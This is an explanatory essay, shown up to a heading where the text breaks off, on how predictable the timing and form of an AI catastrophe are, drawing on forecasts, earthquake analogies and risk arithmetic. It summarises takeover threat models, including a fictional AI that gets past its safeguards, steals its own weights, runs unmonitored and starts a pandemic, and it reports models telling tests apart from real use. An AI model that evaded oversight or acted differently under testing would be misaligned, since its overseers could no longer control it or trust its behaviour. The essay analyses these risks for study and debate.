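# The unpredictable timing and form of an AI-caused catastrophe, and what this means for ranking risks

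## What does it mean to call an AI catastrophe unpredictable?

An AI catastrophe is a disaster that artificial intelligence causes or makes possible, and that kills millions of people or causes a comparable collapse of social order. None has happened yet, but many AI researchers and some governments take the possibility seriously. Those who fear such a catastrophe often say that nobody can forecast when it would come or what it would look like. Sceptics conclude from this that the fear has little basis. Both sides rely on the word "unpredictable", which covers several kinds of ignorance, any of which can be present without the others.

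### Catastrophes and the routes to them

The figure of millions of deaths is somewhat arbitrary, but it is close to common usage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples of catastrophic harm. An existential catastrophe is worse because it causes human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Not every catastrophe is existential, since humanity could in time recover from a war or a plague that killed a hundred million people.

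Some researchers set a lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as damage to democratic norms. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the 10% is not an estimate of the chance that millions of people die.

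A route is one causal path from AI to catastrophe. The most familiar routes begin with a person who wants to do harm. An AI system could help someone with little training to make and release a dangerous pathogen, or help a criminal group or a state to break into the software that runs power grids. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

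Loss of control happens when AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. It does not require anyone to intend harm. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found such scenarios weakly plausible and recommended that institutions keep monitoring the abilities that would enable them.

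Two further routes concern who holds power. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, warns that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could let a government or a small group dominate everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process without a coup or an AI rebellion. States and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and purchases. If AI does the work, that need weakens. For example, a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say. People could lose their influence over many years while the economy grew, and Kulveit and colleagues count this outcome, if permanent, as an existential catastrophe.

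### Five things one might predict

A person who calls any of these events unpredictable could be denying that anyone can foresee:

- whether it happens at all;
- its hazard rate, meaning the chance that it happens in a given year, provided it has not happened yet;
- its date;
- its form, including the route, the size and who or what sets it off;
- the warning signs, meaning anything observable shortly beforehand that would tell people it was coming.

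Simple arithmetic connects the first two items. If the hazard rate is *h* and stays constant, the chance that the event happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. A hazard rate of 1% a year gives a 63% chance over a century, even though the event is very unlikely in any single year. The other items do not follow from the rate, as earthquakes show.

The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that studies earthquakes, states in *PubTalk 1/2018* (2018) that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and that it does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. It defines a prediction as a statement of date, place and magnitude. Its scientists can, however, calculate the probability of a large earthquake in a given area over a number of years. *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, September 2026) reported a new USGS estimate of a 74%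 chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 in the region within 30 years. *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (Aagaard, Blair and colleagues, 2016) had given 72% for the period to 2043.

A 74% chance over 30 years, spread evenly, corresponds to a hazard rate of about 4.4% a year. Even if that figure were exactly right, there would be an 80% chance of the next big earthquake falling between about 2 and 51 years from now, with a 10% chance of it coming earlier and a 10% chance of it coming later. In reality the hazard rate rises slowly as stress builds along the faults, which is why the estimate went up during a decade without a big earthquake. The date is still uncertain. "It could go another hundred years, it could be tomorrow," the seismologist Lucy Jones told ABC News.

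Seismologists get most of their rates by counting past earthquakes, but a good physical theory can supply a rate for a fault with no historical record. *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities, and earthquake prediction?* explains that for these faults, seismologists estimate how fast the two sides slip past each other and work out how long the slip for an earthquake of a given size takes to accumulate. If such an earthquake needs four metres of slip and the fault accumulates one centimetre a year, it should recur about every 400 years.

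The best-known attempt to predict the timing of an event from its average rate took place at Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas fault. Six moderate earthquakes struck there between 1857 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. According to USGS, the seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh predicted in 1985, with 95% confidence, that another would occur by 1993. No such earthquake came by then, and *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California* (1994) acknowledged that the studies behind the 95% figure now looked over-simplified. The earthquake came in September 2004. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that it differed from the prediction in kind as well as in timing.

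The 2004 Parkfield earthquake also came without warning. A dense network of instruments had been set up to record such an earthquake, but Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, found no obvious precursors in the data. Earthquakes do sometimes have warning signs. Several decades ago in China, small tremors and odd animal behaviour led many people to sleep outdoors, and they survived the earthquake that followed. The next large earthquake in China had no precursors and killed thousands, according to USGS. What the agency calls early warning begins only once the ground has started to move somewhere, and gives people seconds or tens of seconds of notice.

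Californians can prepare for earthquakes without knowing when they will happen. USGS focuses on long-term measures such as safer structures instead of short-term prediction, and an engineer can strengthen a bridge without knowing which year it will shake. But the engineer does know roughly how often earthquakes happen and what they can do. They shake the ground, mostly near faults that geologists have mapped, and none can reach magnitude 10 because no known fault is long enough. People preparing for an AI catastrophe have no comparable rate and no agreed picture of what would cause the damage. If humans lose influence gradually, there may not even be a particular day on which it happens.

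### Known odds and deep uncertainty

Car insurance is an everyday example of a risk with known odds. An insurer cannot say whether a particular customer will crash next year, but it can count how many similar drivers, perhaps all those in the same city, crashed in past years. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases that the insurer judges similar enough to learn from. The frequency of crashes among them is the base rate. If 50 out of every 1,000 had a crash in a year, the base rate is 5%, and the insurer can refine it by narrowing the class to drivers of the same age or with the same type of car. Because the insurer covers thousands of people at once, not knowing which of them will crash matters little.

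In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place events on a spectrum according to how reliably past experience predicts them. Past experience is a highly reliable guide to a coin toss. For car accidents, the estimate might shift by about 20% depending on the data chosen, which insurers can tolerate. Geopolitical events are harder to estimate. In 2015 a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each choice would have led to a different base rate. They consider human extinction through AI harder still. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but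 they think none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deep uncertainty, at that end of the spectrum, is a state in which people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. The disagreement about outcomes matters as much as the one about probabilities. The insurer knows what a crash is, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody is yet considering, so nobody can assign them odds. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the difference between the insurer's kind of risk and deep uncertainty is one of degree, and different routes to catastrophe may fall at different points on the spectrum. The history of epidemics has some bearing on a pathogen made with AI's help, but loss of control has no such history. People disagree about whether anyone can defend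 a probability for an event of that sort.

### The argument from unpredictability, and its rival

Different writers supply different parts of the case for acting on an unpredictable danger. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Nobody can forecast the date of an AI catastrophe.
2. Nobody can forecast its form.
3. A clear warning may not come in time.
4. Therefore preparation must start early and be broad.
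5. Therefore AI deserves more priority than its unproven status suggests.

The philosopher Toby Ord defends something close to the first premise in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought. He writes about transformative AI, meaning AI able to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress or by being capable of taking over if it were misaligned (that is, if its goals conflicted with human ones). A person's timeline is their probability distribution over the date such AI arrives. Ord thinks everyone's timeline should be wide, because well-informed experts disagree and many of them are individually unsure. But the arrival of transformative AI is not itself a catastrophe, so even a perfect forecast of when it arrives would leave the date of a catastrophe uncertain.

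For the second premise, the Center for AI Safety cites sudden jumps in AI capabilities and the history of chlorofluorocarbons. Manufacturers put these gases in spray cans, believing they were safe, before scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. The third premise has some support from testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* nevertheless proposes watching for loss of control with the "indications and warning" method that intelligence agencies use.

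Ord uses an analogy to argue from these doubts to early action. A mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not act as if it will stay quiet just because experts also find that outcome credible. Nor can the mayor wait for the doubt to clear, since by then only crude, last-minute responses would remain. This reasoning is sound for the mayor, who has an estimate of the chance and knows it is large. Without such an estimate, the first three premises could also be true of an alien invasion, whose date and form are just as obscure and which might come without notice. AI as Normal Technology points out that governments do not worry much about aliens. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the chance of the event is too large to ignore, and uncertainty about its date and form cannot establish that premise.

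The last step needs still more support, because it ranks AI against other risks. Money and talent spent on AI can't be spent on pandemics or nuclear war. Advocates often base this step on the size of the possible loss. In a simple expected-value calculation, a 1% chance of eight billion deaths counts as much as the certain loss of 80 million lives, but that result depends on the 1% estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude instead that what people cannot forecast should not steer policy. They argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If the probability of an AI catastrophe is a guess, it cannot justify such limits, however eminent the person guessing. They still favour government policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates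 and do some good even if the risk is negligible, but they reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to make existential risk worse.

Ord would agree with much of this. He also wants plans that allow for every credible possibility, and he distrusts single numbers. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about costly measures, and about who has to prove what before a government adopts one. A page for a later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual among the common mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the restriction. A reader who commented under the AI as Normal Technology essay objected that if forecasts in this area are unreliable, so is the forecast that restrictions would raise the risk. The reader added that a government that checks whether its policies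 help if the risk is negligible should also check whether they help if the risk is high.

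## How well can anyone forecast when it would happen?

Almost all published forecasts about advanced AI give a date for a capability, such as AI that can do any office job, rather than a catastrophe. A capability is easier to define, and it has to come first on some routes to catastrophe, such as loss of control, so nobody can date those catastrophes well without some idea of when the capability will arrive.

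### Broad timelines

In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord gives the lasting disagreement among experts as his first reason for keeping a wide range of dates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, thinks the full automation of remote work is as likely to come before 2045 as after. Anyone who settles on a few years around one of these dates has to be almost certain that the people who favour the other are wrong. Ord thinks this is overconfident, because in a disagreement between equals the other side is closer to the truth about half the time.

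His other reason is that individual experts are unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for short timelines because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord reproduces, 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top human experts, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of possibilities, was more than 20 years wide.

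The table compares this with Ord's own forecast and two others. One is from the blogger Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. The other is from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND.

| Forecaster | What the AI can do | Median | Spread |
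|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (March 2026) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord (March 2026) | Take over the world if misaligned, and double the pace of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years away |
| Alexander (2026) | Do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Middle 50%: 2027 to 2045 |
| AI researchers (2023 survey) | Outperform humans at every task | 2047 | 80% interval: from years to centuries away |

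Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different capabilities, as the second column shows. The surveyed researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Even with a single definition, how the question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. But Sarma and colleagues found that substantial disagreement remains when people share definitions and information. People with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

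Kokotajlo's forecast is out of date. On 10 November 2026, he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Assuming nobody deliberately slows development, they now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to match top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In March, Kokotajlo had put only about a 10% chance on arrival before some point in 2027. The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, on the pace of research inside Anthropic.

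The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some people have overreacted to that report. In his blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, whereas all the AI Futures authors consider it likely. The term means an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it couldn't have both. Both sides take 2027 seriously, so they disagree less than Amodei and Erdil do. Their disagreement is also about an earlier step than the one Ord forecasts.

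### The forecasting record

No forecast of transformative AI has been resolved yet, so forecasters can't directly check their accuracy. On smaller questions that have been resolved, they have mostly underestimated AI progress.

In 2021, the community forecast on the website Metaculus was that the first "truly general AI" would arrive in 2049. The forecast moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal, cite these figures in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website. The expected wait fell from 28 years to 10 in two years. If the forecasters had learned nothing new, it would have fallen by at most two years, because each year without general AI rules out the earliest dates and pushes the median later.

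A group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. One miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. A pattern of misses across many questions would be stronger evidence.

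Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, a level Todd had not expected until about 2030. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by July they were already earning at a rate of $100 billion a year.

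Forecasts about mathematical research were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem on that level by the end of 2027.

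A subject can be predictable even when past forecasts of it have all erred in the same direction. If a friend always arrives 20 minutes late, you can predict the arrival quite well by adding 20 minutes. Likewise, forecasters who expect to bring their date forward next year should bring it forward now. Todd traces his own misses to two correctable mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also read test scores as if they rose in a straight line, when on a steady exponential trend a rise from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

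But a correction only works while the bias stays the same, and it has varied with the forecaster and the question. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output and employment.

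Forecasts made only a year ahead have sometimes been very accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters did worse on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where their median was 20 percentage points too low.

The many misses may also come from a single mistake. If AI improved faster after 2024 than people had assumed, maths scores, coding scores and revenue would all have beaten the forecasts. Forecasters would then have learned one useful fact about the past two years, which may not hold for the next five.

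This record weakens one part of Ord's case. If some experts have forecast better than others, their views deserve more weight, and so far the evidence favours people who expected fast progress. But their forecasts have been better mainly on test scores and revenue. Ord defines transformative AI by its effect on the wider world, and people who expected the economy to carry on much as before have also been right so far.

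### Szilard and the Wright brothers

Yudkowsky and Soares use history to argue that even when a technology is easy to see coming, the person who knows most about it can't say when it will arrive. The physicist Leo Szilard was the first to foresee a nuclear chain reaction, and in 1939 he wrote a letter to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said in dejection that powered flight was a thousand years away. In 1903, the *New York Times* suggested that it would take one million to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later.

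Szilard's example supports doubts about forecasting only for the early stage of a technology. In December 1942 physicists in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, and the remaining work was increasingly engineering and production. By August 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, expected to have a uranium bomb by about the start of August 1945. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August. The date had gone from unknowable to predictable in five years, but only for people inside a secret project. Outsiders forecasting AI have a milder version of the same problem, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

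The case of the Wright brothers is weaker. Wilbur Wright told the story himself in a 1908 speech and gave the figure as fifty years. In either version, he was discouraged after a bad season when he made the remark. By late 1902 the brothers could steer a glider, and they mainly needed an engine and propellers. The *New York Times* had estimated how long evolution would need to give wings to a wingless bird, then assumed that engineers might need even longer. The failure of such a poor method doesn't show that a better one would also have failed.

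Both examples also involve technologies that came sooner than somebody expected, but others have come later. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A fair sample of past forecasts would include his and would support a wide range of dates, without favouring the early ones. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it might take another ten years or that a breakthrough might come tomorrow, and they don't claim to know that the date is close.

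### What trends can show

People who think the date is fairly predictable point to long-running trends. Sarma and colleagues consider growth in computing power informative because it follows from hardware economics, and they note that AI performance has risen regularly with it. The best-known performance trend comes from METR, which measures the longest tasks a model can complete, usually with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert.

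Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that the model behind the original ChatGPT could do programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks in March 2023, and GPT-5 could do three-hour tasks in August 2025. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Hamza Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

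If that pace continues, task length will grow tenfold each year. It would go from a week to a month in about seven months, to a working year in about 20 months, and to a 40-year career in a little over three years. The longest of these three lengths is hundreds of times the shortest, but someone with no idea which of them amounts to transformative AI would still have a range of less than three years, compared with almost a century for Ord.

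Task length doesn't measure everything that matters, which weakens this argument. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to check, unlike much human work. Faisal reports that the same models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two from Anthropic and OpenAI that lead its general index of AI capabilities. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, the AI Futures Project said it was unclear whether any finite task length would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers.

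The measurements are also imprecise. In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended. METR has since added longer tasks, though Kinniment and her colleagues state in their title that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

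Trends can also speed up or slow down, and the improvement of Anthropic's models seems to have sped up in the past year. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) that METR studied the company's internal research for 11 weeks and found that its models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused this. Most of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research, so a forecaster who watched only computing power would have missed it.

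Specialists also failed to predict how much AI would speed up progress. Lifland and colleagues estimate that it is now doing so by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their own forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed many details from the public version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes checking harder but said the details could help others go faster, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

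Agreement between methods can therefore make a forecast seem more reliable than it is. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from task length, company revenue and the speed-up of programmers all gave nearly the same date for automated coding, and he became somewhat more confident. By November, he and his colleagues had concluded that their model had missed something important. Their new estimates for a superhuman AI researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028. These estimates are close together, but they all depend on recent trends or on METR's finding.

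Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years, and they think this agreement strengthens the signal. But the forecasts were still far apart when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026. Markets and computing-power models centred on the 2030s, while the latest large survey gave 2047.

AI may improve these forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how far that skill extends to other kinds of question. A year ago, AI did much worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first. Questions about what AI will do after it reaches some level of ability are conditional.

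### From the date of a capability to the date of a catastrophe

Mowshowitz lists several dates that people mix up when they talk about timelines. AI might first reach a certain ability and only later affect the physical world. At some point humans might lose the power to change the outcome, and the AI's takeover might become visible only after that. The length of each delay is uncertain, so the later dates are harder to forecast than the earlier ones.

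Alexander estimates one of these delays, the time from when AI can do 90% of knowledge work to a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that the delay is less than 3 years, a 50% chance that it is at most 10 years, and a 75% chance that it is at most 50. His 25th and 75th percentiles for this delay are 47 years apart, compared with 18 years for when AI will be able to do that work. Even after the point of no return, there might be no catastrophe, since the AI might not want to harm anyone.

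An invented example shows how the two kinds of uncertainty combine. Suppose there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, spread evenly over that time. Suppose also that once it has arrived, the hazard rate for a catastrophe is 2% a year, and that it was zero before. If the AI does arrive within the five years, it will on average be present for half of them, or 2.5 years. The chance of a catastrophe within five years is therefore roughly

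0.20 × 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, or 1%.

Ord also gives about a 20% chance of arrival within five years, but the 2% hazard rate has no basis in evidence, and the result depends heavily on it. With a rate of 0.2% a year the result would be 0.1%, and with 10% a year about 4.5%. Two people could therefore agree about when AI will arrive and still differ by a factor of 45 about the danger in the next five years.

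Even if transformative AI arrived tomorrow and the annual risk of catastrophe stayed at 2%, the median wait would be 34 years, with an 80% interval from about 5 to 114 years. If people made AI safe after ten years, reducing the risk to zero, there would be an 82% chance that the catastrophe never happened.

The date the AI arrives would be a good guide to the date of a catastrophe only if most of the danger came soon afterwards. Some forecasters believe it would. After the METR report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. For someone with that view, forecasting the capability is nearly the same as forecasting the catastrophe. Someone who expects decades of manageable risk would disagree about what AI would do once it exists, and neither METR's task lengths nor a Metaculus date can resolve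 that disagreement.

Human choices also make the timing harder to forecast. Since August the AI Futures Project has based its forecasts on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but they no longer describe what the group expects if governments or companies step in. Unlike an earthquake forecast, an AI forecast can also affect the outcome. A widely believed forecast of dangerous AI in 2027 could lead governments to delay it or companies to race to build it.

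The invented example also leaves out every catastrophe that could happen before transformative AI arrives. A terrorist might use a much weaker system to help design a pathogen. The timing would then depend on when someone with the motive gained access to enough help, and the dates in the table above are of little use in predicting that.

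## How much can be known in advance about the form it would take?

People know far more about how a terrorist might use AI to make a pathogen than about when one might try. Chin simplifies this route to three steps: a model can help make a weapon, someone releases it, and many people are hurt or killed. A government can look for ways to prevent each step. Chin mapped six routes in this way, including environmental and geopolitical ones, because few writers had explained step by step how today's AI could threaten humanity.

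Some people think that descriptions of the worst outcomes have to be vague. They argue that nobody can predict the moves of a more capable opponent, that there are too many routes to catastrophe to list, or that AI models gain abilities and faults without warning. Any of these arguments could fail without affecting the others.

### Losing to a stronger player

Stockfish is a chess program that beats every human. A novice who plays against it can be almost certain of losing without being able to say how, since a novice who could predict all its moves would play as well as it does.

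Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to AI in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they are confident that a superintelligence would destroy humanity, although they can't say what strategy it would use or what technologies it would invent. They consider the outcome an "easy call" if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, but they consider its arrival date and the steps by which it would win "hard calls".

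The novice's confidence rests on Stockfish's long record of wins, whereas no superintelligence exists yet. The novice also knows that Stockfish is trying to win. Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument that the AI would be hostile. They argue that training produces strange preferences and that keeping people alive is rarely the best way to satisfy them. The chess analogy gives no reason to expect a fight, and at most shows who would win one.

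Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* disputes even the claim about who would win. Chess players see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to calculate many moves ahead. But a general doesn't know everything about the enemy, and a biologist often has to run an experiment to find out whether an idea works. Experiments take time, however clever their designer. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to work out the secrets of DNA. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), they answer this objection by saying that the AI would simulate what it could, get more out of existing data, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that it would make every invention easy.

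Chess players also start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. An AI that turned against people would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. A big enough handicap prevents any player from winning. Even Stockfish could not win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. *Precedents for the unprecedented* responds to this objection with historical cases in which a small group took over a much larger society. After conquering England, for example, the Normans reorganised landholding, law and the church so that power ran through their own networks. But the Normans arrived with an army, and a fair sample would also include failed invasions.

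The novice could also easily avoid humiliation by running another copy of Stockfish and playing the moves it recommends. Understanding AI therefore argues that the relevant contest is between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep the advisers on their side, and that the AIs might cooperate with each other instead. The gap between the best AI and the second-best also matters. Understanding AI predicts that rival companies will catch up within months, but a lead of a few months matters more if AI is speeding up AI research, as METR found it was at Anthropic.

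### Adding up the routes

Someone who finds every route unlikely may still worry because there are so many. Suppose there are ten, each with a 2% chance of leading to a catastrophe over some period. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

Now suppose that all ten depend on one shared condition, such as companies failing to make AI that follows human wishes, and that this condition has a 10% probability. Each route still has a 2% chance overall, so it must have a 20% chance if the condition holds. If the routes are otherwise independent, the total is

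0.10 × (1 − 0.80^10) ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

The shared condition halves the total, even though the estimate for each route is the same. With a hundred such routes, the total would be 87% if they were independent, but it could never exceed 10% if they all needed the shared condition. A long list of scenarios is therefore weak evidence of a large risk until someone has worked out what the scenarios have in common. Real routes share only some of their conditions. Most stories of AI takeover require an AI that acts against human wishes, but a terrorist could use an obedient AI to help carry out an attack with a pathogen.

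Shared conditions also affect which precautions are worth taking. In the second example, blocking one route completely would only reduce the total from 8.9% to 8.7%, while halving the probability of the shared condition would halve the total. This is one reason to plan for a range of scenarios instead of preparing for the most vivid one.

No list of routes is likely to be complete. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Its list of dangers includes swarms of drones, weapons that nobody has yet thought of, and a takeover by the people who control the AI. If the past century had run ten times as fast, about 200 days would have passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. In such a decade, people might learn what a new danger looked like only months before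 they had to deal with it.

The opposite mistake is to put too much faith in one detailed story. Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on an imaginary AI called Sable. In Kraus's summary, Sable gets past its safeguards, steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), runs a copy that nobody monitors, gains access to biology labs, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence, and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. If each of these seven steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a 21% chance.

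In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt thinks most such stories are "far too specific to be probable". Each added detail can only lower a story's probability, but it often makes the story feel more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone. The invasion gives forecasters a reason for the suspension, which makes it easier to imagine.

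Steinhardt adds that stories tend to have short, simple chains of causes, whereas real catastrophes have many causes at once. According to the leading theory of the Black Death, a changing climate drove rodents into populated parts of Asia, and famine had already weakened people in Europe when the disease arrived.

None of this shows that the outcome of the Sable story is unlikely. If Sable failed to steal its weights, it might try something else. Any particular sequence of 40 chess moves is extremely improbable, but a novice still loses to an expert. The economist Tyler Cowen regards all specific scenarios as unlikely, which would include the hopeful ones.

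History narrows the possibilities a little. Steinhardt found 17 events that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, and all of them were wars, famines or epidemics. He infers that a cause of global catastrophe must either be large from the start, like a change in climate, or be able to grow, as a virus does by copying itself and an army does by coordinating many people. AI systems can copy themselves, and developers can train them to coordinate. By this reasoning, a faulty AI that can neither spread nor coordinate with others is less likely to cause millions of deaths, unless it sets off an older cause, such as a war.

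### Abilities and faults that appear without notice

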